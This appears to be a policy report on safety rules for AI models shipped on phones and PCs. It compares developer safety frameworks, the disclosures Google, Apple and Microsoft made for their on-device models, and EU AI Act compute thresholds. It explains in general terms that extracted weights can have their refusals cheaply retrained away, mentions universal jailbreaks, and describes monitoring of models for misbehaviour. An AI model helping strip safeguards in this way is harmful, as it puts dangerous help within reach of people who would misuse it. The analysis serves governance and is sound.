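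The same document describes the right test for a shipped model. OpenAI tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, using a version that almost never refuses. It adjusts the effort to the access people will have, for example "doing finetuning if the weights will be released." Google wants its testers to use suitable tools and plenty of computing power, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning in that passage. The difference matters for a model on a phone, because the phone's owner can retrain it.

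OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly easier, and needs security controls, as well as safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

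OpenAI's framework deals with small models mostly in a footnote. Models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think they have become significantly more capable. Compressing a harmless model doesn't usually make it dangerous. The exemption doesn't cover models whose parent is above High, a case that is becoming more relevant. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A phone model distilled from such a parent might inherit very little of the dangerous ability or a worrying amount, and only a test would show which. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

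OpenAI also lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards. This means giving people more or less access depending on how much OpenAI trusts them, and the options include rate limits, fine-tuning and the weights themselves. It could cover a hospital that wants to run a model on its own servers, but not a consumer app, because OpenAI has no way of vetting each user.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI promises to choose safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy." This wording is broad enough to cover a model on a phone, but the document applies only to models that those laws define as frontier or systemic-risk, partly by how much computing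 power went into training them. OpenAI also promises to encrypt "unreleased model weights" and monitor access to them, but does not define "unreleased."

### Anthropic's two routes to harm

Anthropic has no rule for publishing weights. Its Claude models are hosted, so the question may simply not have come up.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. At this threshold, it says developers should make a strong argument that such people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights." For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which include classifiers (separate models that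 screen prompts and answers), access controls and security for the weights.

A shipped model fits neither route neatly. Someone who uses it inside the app is using a product surface, but someone who copies the file from their own disk and retrains the model is not. It would be odd to call that theft in Anthropic's sense, which is about attackers getting into a company's systems. Anthropic could add a third route for weights that the developer hands over on purpose, and its general standard, a strong argument that catastrophe doesn't become significantly more likely, would apply unchanged.

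The policy's change log contains a good reason to do so. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security measures at the time need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which it thought was "more likely to occur through a universal jailbreak than via model theft." A universal jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question. If someone extracted the weights from a popular app, removed the model's refusals and posted the result online, large numbers of people would also have an unguarded model, without needing a jailbreak.

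Two of Anthropic's procedures could still apply to a Claude model shipped on devices. Its regular Risk Reports cover "all publicly deployed models," frontier or not, which is a wider scope than Google's definition. The officer in charge of the policy also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and so would presumably review a deal to put a model on a manufacturer's phones.

Anthropic has weakened its safety commitments. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated most of its stricter standards as recommendations for the industry that it can't promise to follow alone.

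### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung starts from on-device AI. In its framework, it promises a safety assessment for every model, using public benchmarks for problems like toxicity, bias and untruthfulness. Separate testers then attack the model in an isolated environment, report what they find and later check that developers have fixed it. If the problems are serious enough, Samsung may retrain the model or choose a safer one.

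Samsung's framework sets no capability thresholds that would keep a model off the phone, and it doesn't discuss publishing weights. This seems to be because Samsung mostly worries about models that insult or misinform their users, and about attackers who interfere with the product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly worry about users who want to hurt other people. A phone model could do very well on Samsung's benchmarks and still be useful to a criminal who has removed its refusals.

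Google's framework could sensibly adopt Samsung's promise to assess every model, including the small ones. Samsung would need thresholds from the other frameworks before its assessments could detect the most serious risks.

### What other developers' models are allowed to excuse

All three frontier developers' frameworks let them relax their requirements if a competitor has already released a similar model. This may be the most important clause in each framework for models shipped on devices, because comparable open-weight models are often available.

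As part of its ordinary process for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their safeguards work. Google reasons that if others are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." It can also lower its recommended security level for a model that is no more capable than others with weaker protection. It doesn't have to tell the public when it has relied on this argument.

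OpenAI is stricter. It may lower its requirements only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer." OpenAI would easily meet the last condition for a device-shipped model if the competitor had published its weights, because some encryption and a filter in the app give more protection than a public download, even if both can soon be bypassed.

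If Anthropic decides that industry-wide AI risk is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how much the comparison mattered, and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small.

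Whether the reasoning behind these clauses is sound depends on the baseline and how quickly it changes. A company following OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules would have to say publicly that it was using this argument to justify a dangerous phone model, while Google could weigh the same argument in private.

### The gap between the two kinds of safeguard

When a developer hosts a model, its security and deployment safeguards support each other. Monitoring can catch someone who gets past the filters, and securing the weights prevents anyone from removing the filters altogether. Google says it protects weights because losing control of them "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model."

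Shipping a model on devices removes the condition that each kind of safeguard relies on. Security safeguards depend on the weights staying inside the company. Anthropic (2026) lists measures from its October 2024 plans, including requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, giving researchers tools that don't touch the weights directly, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Restricting a company's own researchers this tightly would make little sense if the company then sent the same weights to every customer with a capable laptop.

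Deployment safeguards assume that the provider can see how people use the model. In the same plans, Anthropic described four layers: access controls, instant filtering of prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. In the slower monitoring, a small model could scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. A phone that can barely hold one small model has no room for a stronger one to monitor it, and the phone's owner could turn off the monitoring anyway.

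Monitoring also requires increasing amounts of computing. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has monitored its most capable models during research with detectors that inspect every token as the model produces it and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. It estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. That work is about models misbehaving inside OpenAI, but it illustrates how much of modern AI safety depends on the developer running the computers the model runs on.

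OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four main protections: model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is in the weights, so a copy of the file would include none of the others, and fine-tuning can undo alignment.

The developer could try to make the weights less dangerous. OpenAI lists filtering the training data, or making the model unlearn specific knowledge, among the measures that could show a model is robust against misuse. It accepts that one strong argument can be enough for a given threat, so a shipped model wouldn't necessarily fail for lack of monitoring. Of these frameworks' measures, leaving dangerous knowledge out of training seems best suited to phones, since it doesn't rely on a server or the user's cooperation. The developer would still have to show that attackers couldn't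 cheaply teach the model the missing knowledge.

Google and OpenAI both promise to guard access to "unreleased" model parameters. If Gemini Nano's weights count as unreleased, they should have that protection, which a plain file in a browser folder doesn't provide. If they count as released, Google should at least be able to say when it weighed the benefits and risks of releasing them, as it would for an openly published model that had reached a threshold. As the frameworks stand, a company could treat the weights as released when asked about security, then treat the same weights as private when asked about openness.

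The sensible reading is that weights count as released once the company sends them to the public, however they are packaged. A shipped model would then face the harder test that OpenAI already applies to published weights, instead of security rules it can't satisfy. Developers could make this change with one sentence in their frameworks.

### Whether the gap matters yet

A developer's best defence is that none of this currently has any practical effect, because models small enough for a phone fall far below every threshold. Google's framework supports this argument by treating any model that reaches no capability level as an acceptable risk for deployment without further safeguards. That would apply equally to a hosted model, a phone model and a public download. OpenAI's footnote on distilled models applies the same reasoning.

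The thresholds are also high. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. A phone model with 4 billion parameters is very probably still weaker overall than the best OpenAI models of that time. If those models didn't need strict safeguards, Gemini Nano probably doesn't either.

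The most obvious limit of this defence is that outsiders have to take it on trust. Google hasn't promised to test models that aren't at the frontier, so "far below every threshold" may be a measurement or an assumption.

The frameworks also cover only the most extreme harms. Fraud and harassment do a great deal of damage but fall far short of OpenAI's standard of thousands of deaths, and a small model is more likely to help with them than with a biological weapon. The companies handle lesser harms under other policies, which often rely on monitoring. For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, OpenAI argues that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring offers very little protection when a model runs offline.

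Dangerous capabilities can also develop quickly. Less than seventeen months after saying that none of its models posed severe risks in these areas, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Small models lag behind the largest ones, but distillation helps them catch up, and nobody knows how long the lag will last for any particular dangerous skill.

A mistake about what a shipped model can do is also harder to correct. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound" on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. The company can retest a hosted model and add safeguards, but new safeguards wouldn't reach extracted copies of a phone model. A phone model therefore needs a wider margin below the threshold than a hosted model, and none of these frameworks provides for one.

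## How Google, Apple and Microsoft released the models they ship on devices

Samsung's folding phones of July 2026 were the first devices to carry Gemini Nano 4, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (2026). Google had built the model from Gemma 4, which anyone can download. It had published a model card (a short document on how a developer made and tested a model) for Gemma 4, but it doesn't seem to have published one for Gemini Nano 4. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed 53 cards on 23 November 2026, and the only "Nano" among them was Nano Banana, an image generator.

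Apple and Microsoft have left similar gaps. The safety tests that the three companies describe for on-device models mostly check whether the model produces offensive or dangerous text on request, the same tests a company would run on a hosted chatbot. The launch documents contain no results on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and no tests of how it behaves after an outsider retrains it.

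A lack of published results doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Companies keep a lot of testing private, and a detailed account of what a model gets right about weapons would be bad to publish. But outsiders can judge only by the public record.

| Model | Safety documents | Tests the company describes | Who gets to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Model card and technical report | Harmful content, with filters off | Anyone, for almost any purpose |
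| Gemini Nano 4 (Google) | No model card by late November 2026 | Unknown | Apps, through Android and under Google's terms |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (Google) | Model card | Collisions, motion quality, attacks by testers | Selected testers |
| AFM 3 on-device models (Apple) | Launch announcement, with a technical report promised | Attacks by testers in many languages | Apps, through Apple's software and under its terms |
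| Phi Silica (Microsoft) | Platform card without evaluation figures | Filters and answers on sensitive topics | Apps that Microsoft authorizes |
| Aion 1.0 (Microsoft) | Launch announcements | None mentioned at the main launch | Planned as open weights (Instruct) and as part of Windows (Plan) |

### What Google tested in Gemma 4

Google published Gemma 4 in five sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence and intended the two smallest, E2B and E4B, for phones. The "E" stands for "effective." E2B has 5.1 billion parameters, but only 2.3 billion do the main calculation. The rest are large lookup tables, which probably explains why the version for Pixel 10 phones takes up 3.11 GB.

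Each size of Gemma comes in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned one. Refusals are usually trained in after pre-training, so anyone who wants a Gemma model without them can start from the pre-trained version. The filters Google lists for its pre-training data cover child sexual abuse material, some personal information and content that breaks its policies, but none is aimed specifically at knowledge of weapons or hacking.

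Google DeepMind promises "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models" in the model card for Gemma 4. Testers turned off safety filters and looked for five kinds of output: child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment, and "dangerous content" such as encouraging suicide or giving instructions for causing real-world harm. Google reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures.

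Google was right to test Gemma with the filters off, since people who download the weights don't have to run the filters. But the model's own refusals stayed on. A content-safety test measures how often a model produces forbidden material, so a model that could provide detailed information about nerve agents can pass by refusing to. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help if it didn't refuse. Google published only content-safety results, but dangerous-capability results matter more once the weights are public, because people can remove the refusals for a few dollars.

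Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company looked for ways in which Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model, could give someone meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, drawing on case studies and expert surveys, among other sources. The report says that any estimate of the resulting harm is highly uncertain. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a single sentence on such work, in which Google says it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while keeping to its Frontier Safety Framework. The sentence cites the framework's 2024 announcement, though Google had released version 3.1 three months before the report.

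Google's framework calls for a full assessment only of frontier models, and Gemma 4 isn't one. The most likely explanation is that the company made a quick check, found nothing close to a capability level and moved on. The phone-sized models' benchmark scores are consistent with this. E4B correctly answered 58.6% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, but completed only 8% of Terminal Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks. E2B completed 3%. A model that fails nearly all such tasks is unlikely to run a serious cyberattack by itself, although these scores are for the models as released, and a determined attacker would train them further.

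Results on the same tests are less reassuring for the largest Gemma, which has 31 billion parameters. It scored 84.3% on the science questions and 36% on the command-line tasks, and Google gives it the same few sentences about safety as the 2-billion-parameter version.

Google says Gemma and its hosted Gemini models go through the same tests, so publishing Gemma's weights doesn't seem to have changed its testing much. It did change the documentation, because outside developers need some before they will build on a model. Gemma has a model card, a technical report and advice for developers, while Gemini Nano 4 has a page of programming instructions.

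Google makes two other promises about Gemma in the technical report. It says it shares models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks," which resembles the open-release clause in its framework. It also commits to "monitoring downstream model usage." That seems ambitious, because Google can look only at the variants that people post publicly, and it counts more than 100,000 Gemma variants and over 400 million downloads since the first generation in its launch post for Gemma 4.

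### Whether the results carry over to Gemini Nano 4

According to Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, code written for Gemma 4 will run unchanged on Gemini Nano 4, which adds "additional performance optimizations." If Google has only made the model smaller and faster, Gemma's results should mostly hold for Nano. Google's compressed versions of Gemma 4 for phones store weights in a mix of 2 and 4 bits, which cuts the memory E4B's text model needs from 9 GB to 2.3 GB. Google reports minimal loss of quality.

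Google hasn't said what else it changed in the model. Further fine-tuning, even for a harmless purpose such as better summaries, could change how readily the model refuses requests. Google could clear this up in one paragraph.

The model's role on the phone has also changed. Android Authority lists task automation among the features that Gemini Nano 4 powers, and Li reports in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that this automation now works with over 40 apps. Google tested Gemma's answers to text and images, but such tests would not catch the errors a model can make when it helps operate other developers' apps, such as sending a message to the wrong person. Google may well have tested for these errors separately, since they annoy customers, but the public can't tell from the Gemma documents.

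### Google's rules for apps

Gemini Nano comes with many more rules than Gemma does. Under Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which predate Nano 4, app developers may not:

- try to extract the model's weights or copy the model
- use it to develop competing models
- try to get around its safety features
- use it in clinical practice or to give medical advice
- put it in an app that people under 18 are likely to use

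Developers also have to follow Google's policy on prohibited uses and use only the features in its documentation. The second rule limits very little, because one documented feature accepts any prompt. Google's *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service*, which covered an early experimental programme, also barred developers from using Nano to power another programming interface, through which they could have made the model available to other software.

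Android enforces some limits directly. Google gives each app a quota, and an app that sends too many requests in a short time gets an error. A longer-term quota, such as a daily one, caps how much battery the app can use on AI. Only the app open on the screen can use the model. These limits seem designed to stop apps from draining phones, but they would also hinder someone trying to generate scam messages in bulk.

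These restrictions don't apply to Gemma 4. Its Apache licence lets people copy, modify and sell the model, and doesn't list any prohibited uses. A developer of a homework app for 14-year-olds isn't allowed to call Gemini Nano 4, but could include Gemma 4 E2B, the model that one version of Nano 4 comes from. A criminal who wants the weights of Nano 4 Full could download E4B for free instead of breaking Google's terms.

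So the ban on extraction can't do much for public safety, at least for this generation. It does protect whatever Google added to make Nano fast and keeps rivals from building on Google's work, both ordinary commercial aims.

### A robot model for selected testers

Google has been much more careful with its robot model, giving it only to trusted testers, as it did with the 2025 version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card from 30 July, describes the new model, which is based partly on Gemma. It learns to control unfamiliar robots much faster than the older model. On one type of robot that Google introduced only late in training, its success rate was 75.6%, against 33.3% for the older model.

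The safety tests focus on physical accidents. Google tracked how often robots collided, how well they moved and how they coped with unfamiliar situations, and had testers try to make them misbehave. It argues that the model largely avoids the usual risks of AI-generated content because it can output only movements. This does rule out harmful text, such as instructions for making a poison, but a person could still tell a robot arm to hurt someone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, written for the 2025 version, listed misuse among the risks and mentioned new ways of jailbreaking robots. The 2026 card no longer lists misuse and does not explain why.

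Most of the protections Google recommends are outside the weights. It advises testers to add a separate reasoning model that judges whether an action is sensible, control software that prevents collisions, and hardware with its own safety mechanisms. Testers can leave any of these out, which is presumably one reason Google wants to know who they are.

The likely reasons for Google's caution with this release are that robots can injure people, the product is unfinished, and Google wants feedback from experienced users. The danger of the underlying language model is an unlikely reason, because Google makes Gemma available to everyone. Google published a model card for this model, which has only a handful of users, but apparently not for the one headed for millions of phones.

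### Apple's on-device models

In June 2026, Apple announced AFM 3 Core Advanced and the smaller AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion parameters, without publishing the weights of either. Neither model has a public counterpart to compare it with.

In Apple's evaluations, human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to those of the 2025 model on 45.6% of prompts and the older model's on 23.3%. For dictation, they preferred AFM 3 Core Advanced to Apple's previous system by 44.7% to 17.6%. The section on safety has no figures. Apple describes a list of sensitive topics, extra training in many languages, separate guardrail models for each language, and human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get bad answers, with help from native speakers. This work is sensible for a phone sold worldwide, because a filter that works in English may not work in Vietnamese.

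All of it concerns what users might see on their screens. Apple says it looks for ways people could misuse its tools, but it reports nothing about weapons, hacking or deliberate retraining. It promised a technical report with updated evaluations later in the summer. It published the report on the previous generation, Apple (2025), in July of that year. If Apple has run severe-risk tests, a technical report would be the natural place to publish the results.

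Apple lets outside developers adapt the model, which is unusual for private weights. They can train LoRA-style adapters, which are small add-ons, and load them with their apps. Apple (2025) defines an adapter in its developer agreement as one that fine-tunes the model for a purpose its acceptable-use rules permit, so an adapter trained to remove the model's refusals would presumably break the agreement. The clause reprinted in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* also requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" and keep their adapters compatible with Apple's current model. AppleMagazine reported that the June 2026 revision moved AI into its own subsection and updated the terms for using Apple's models.

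Developers made these promises and have something to lose if they break them. In macOS 27, Apple's "fm serve" command makes it easy for other programs on a Mac to reach the model, because it accepts prompts in a format that many of them already use for hosted chatbots. A developer who had built a tool on the command asked on Apple's forum, in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, whether distributing the tool was allowed. The developer asked because the legal notice forbids programmatic use of Apple's models "except as expressly permitted." The rules were unclear even to a developer careful enough to ask, and less careful developers probably won't read them.

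In its terms for ordinary users, Apple also says its AI features "may be subject to" usage limits. That passage does not distinguish between a model in Apple's data centers, where every request costs Apple money, and one on the customer's phone.

### Microsoft's models in Windows

Phi Silica is the small language model that Microsoft ships with Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows laptops and desktops with an AI chip. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* says the model "does not have publicly released evaluation metrics." Microsoft does test whether the model's answers are consistent and follow instructions, whether its content filters work, and whether it runs properly on supported hardware, but it keeps the results private. The card's description of these tests does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

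Microsoft has published several other models in the Phi family as open weights. Their results may not apply to Phi Silica, because Microsoft describes this version's tuning and optimization as unique to it.

The filters cover both prompts and answers. Microsoft names four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and app developers can make the filter stricter or looser in each. The worst material stays blocked whatever setting they choose. The four categories don't obviously cover fraud or malware. A phishing email, for example, need not fall into any of them.

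Microsoft keeps some control over Phi Silica by deciding which apps can use it. The model is a "Limited Access Feature," so developers need a special authorization or token from Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Phi Silica* adds that an app needs a verified package identity before it can use the Windows AI features. Microsoft could in principle refuse a suspicious app. The card also lists as a security benefit that the model runs inside the operating system and has no connection to the outside world. This helps protect the weights from remote attackers, but the person most able to copy them is the device's user.

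In June 2026, Microsoft announced two successors to its current Windows model and took a different approach to each. According to Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), Aion 1.0 Instruct is smaller and faster than the current model and would both ship in the Edge browser and be released as open weights on Hugging Face. Microsoft (2026) first put a preview into test versions of Edge, asked developers for feedback and planned the open release for July. Whether shipping a model counts as releasing it hardly matters in this case, since Microsoft intended to do both. People with the test browser could have had the weights for weeks before the planned open release.

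Aion 1.0 Plan has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft said it would ship inside Windows on capable machines. It can reason through a task, use other software, manage files and direct smaller agents without an internet connection. Microsoft didn't announce an open release of Plan. It also didn't mention safety tests when it introduced either model, though much of the same announcement was about software that restricts which files and networks an AI agent can reach. Those restrictions protect a user from an agent that goes wrong, but they don't stop a user who controls them and wants the agent to do harm.

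### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can do some of the testing that a company hasn't published if they can download a close counterpart of its on-device model. A university lab worried about Gemini Nano 4 can download Gemma 4 E4B, remove its refusals, train it on data a criminal might use and measure how much help it gives. The results won't be exact, because of Google's unexplained optimizations, but they should be close enough to show whether there is a problem. Microsoft's plan for Aion 1.0 Instruct would allow the same check, with less guesswork about how the two versions differ.

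Nobody can do this for Aion 1.0 Plan or AFM 3 Core Advanced without first extracting the weights from the product, which could break the company's terms. Google's terms for Gemini Nano forbid extracting the weights.

These two models also most need checking, because they are the largest in this group and shipped models are usually defended as too small to be dangerous. Apple's uses at most 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at once, so it may be less capable than its size suggests. Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan is harder to dismiss as too small. As a rough comparison, the Gemma 4 model closest to it in size, with 12 billion parameters, scored 78.8% on the science questions where E4B scored 58.6%, and completed 18% of the command-line jobs where E4B completed 8%. Aion 1.0 Plan could be better or worse than that, but Microsoft designed it for the kind of multi-step computer work that the phone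 models mostly fail at.

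## How EU law classifies a model inside an app or operating system

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for models that run on people's own devices. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products, apply however a company distributes the model. A company that ships such a model has legal duties under these rules if it has placed the model on the EU market, and fewer duties if the model qualifies as open source.

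Gemini Nano probably counts as a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act, but it probably doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. If so, Google has to produce more documentation for the model inside Chrome than for Gemma 4, which anyone can download.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest account of how regulators interpret these rules. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules through its AI Office and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. However, the guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

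### When a company has placed a model on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. The Commission's nine examples include building a model into a mobile app offered through app stores, uploading a model to a public repository, selling access to it over the internet, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure.

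The examples of placing a model on the market don't include browsers or operating systems. But under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that builds its own model into its own AI system and then supplies the system has also placed the model on the market. Google did this with Gemini Nano in Chrome and Android, Apple with its on-device models, and Microsoft with Phi Silica. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists "integration into applications" as a way to place a model on the market.

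Whether the EU AI Act covers a model doesn't depend on whether anyone can access its weights, so the answer is the same for a hosted chatbot, a public download and a model locked inside a phone. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases publicly may fall under the Act. The Commission's ninth example supports this, because it covers a company that uses a model only internally, if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others.

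The company that supplies a model under its own name is normally its provider, the Act's term for whoever has the legal duties. Google is the provider of Gemini Nano, and an app developer who calls it through Android is not. Apple would be the provider of its AFM 3 models even if Google developed parts of them on Apple's behalf.

Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market before that date, they have until 2 August 2027. Gemini Nano has been in Chrome since 2024, so Google could probably claim the later date for early versions. That would be harder for Gemini Nano 4, which Google built from a model released in 2026.

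### Why a shipped model usually isn't open source

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give documentation to developers who build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The open-source exemption removes these three duties, but every provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

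To get the exemption, a provider must meet conditions on licensing, monetisation and publication. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission says a licence fails if, for example, it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The Commission accepts identity checks and proportionate restrictions aimed at serious safety risks, so a licence that banned weapons work could still pass.

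Google's terms for Gemini Nano forbid copying the model or extracting its weights, so it does not qualify as open-source under the EU AI Act. Google's ban on using the model to develop competitors would also be hard to defend as a safety measure. Gemma 4's Apache licence grants all four rights the Act requires of an open-source licence: access, use, modification and distribution.

The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission interprets this broadly, treating a model as monetised if the provider hosts it exclusively on a website that shows paid advertisements, or collects personal data in return for access, unless it needs the data strictly for the model's security. None of the Commission's examples covers a model that people get by buying a phone. Whether that counts as monetisation could matter for a manufacturer that gave its AI model an open licence but offered the weights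 only on its own phones.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and enough information to use the model, including its abilities and limitations and the tools needed to build it into other software. The file that Chrome downloads comes with none of this for use outside Chrome. The copies of Gemini Nano on Hugging Face don't help Google either, because the uploaders couldn't grant rights that Google had kept.

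It makes sense that the less open model brings more paperwork. The exemption exists because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. An app developer can take Gemma apart to see how it works but can't lawfully do that with Gemini Nano, so the developer needs the documentation more for Nano.

The Act doesn't require Google to publish a model card for Gemini Nano 4, which lacks a public one, and Google may have written the documentation and kept it private. But developers who build the model into their apps can ask for the parts of the documentation intended for them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to answer requests for information within 14 days in normal circumstances. Since August 2026, developers have also had a channel for complaining to the AI Office about providers that don't comply, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

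Google might argue that Gemini Nano 4 is just a version of Gemma 4 and shares its exemption. The Commission does treat anything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. But the exemption depends on public weights, and Google hasn't published the weights of the optimized version. The guidelines don't address a model with one open version and one closed version, so the argument has some chance, but a regulator would probably want to know how much the two differ.

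### How much computing makes a model general-purpose

This applies only if the model is general-purpose. As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its provider used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier draft suggested 10²². The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the models below 10²³ in its sample were academic and non-profit research projects, which it didn't consider representative.

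For a standard language model, the Commission estimates training compute as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Google and Apple don't say how many tokens they use for their phone models. The language models in the Commission's worked examples used between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion, so 30 trillion is a reasonable assumption for a recent one. A phone model with 4 billion parameters would then need:

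6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about seven times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Act sets a higher threshold, 10²⁵, for models with "systemic risk," the most capable models, whose developers have extra safety duties. The phone model is at about one-fourteenth of that threshold. To reach it by this route, the developer would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens.

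The same assumption gives rough figures for other models that companies ship on devices:

| Model | Parameters | Estimated training compute | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gemma model in Chrome | 197 million | 3.5 × 10²² | No | No |
| Typical phone model | 4 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan | 14 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | Up to 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |

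The figure for Apple's model is probably too high, because the formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, and Apple's uses only a fraction of them at once. The true token counts could also be well above or below 30 trillion. None of the larger models is close enough to 10²⁵ for a moderate error to change whether it reaches that threshold.

A model's parameter count doesn't reliably show whether it passes the lower mark of 10²³ FLOP. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the mark after training on 3.3 trillion tokens, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it after training on 36 trillion. The Commission also allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would probably exclude a phone's dictation model if it did nothing else. A capable enough model below the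 mark could still count as general-purpose.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, and the Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 100,000 times less. By this measure, an app developer who fine-tunes a model for proofreading would almost never become a provider, and neither would a person who extracts a phone model and trains away its refusals.

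### What distillation changes

For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission has providers count only the operations that directly updated the model's weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they count cumulative compute, which includes nearly all the computation that made the model more capable.

A provider that distills a small model from a larger one doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. If Apple distilled its models from Gemini and did nothing else with Gemini's weights, Gemini's training compute doesn't count toward Apple's total.

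But the provider must count the compute its parent model used to write training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

Generating a small model's training data can take more computation than training the model itself. Suppose the parent model uses 500 billion parameters for each token it generates, at about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² FLOP per token. Generating 5 trillion tokens for the phone model would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the phone model's own 7.2 × 10²³ gives a total of 5.7 × 10²⁴, a little over half of the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer generated 10 trillion tokens and kept the best half, the total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁵. The phone model would then be over the threshold, almost entirely because of the computation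 used to generate its training data.

The developer could contest that result. The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption, and a provider can try to show that its model isn't among the most capable available, for instance with benchmark scores. This should be easy for a 4-billion-parameter model. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use filters or other safeguards to argue that the model is safe.

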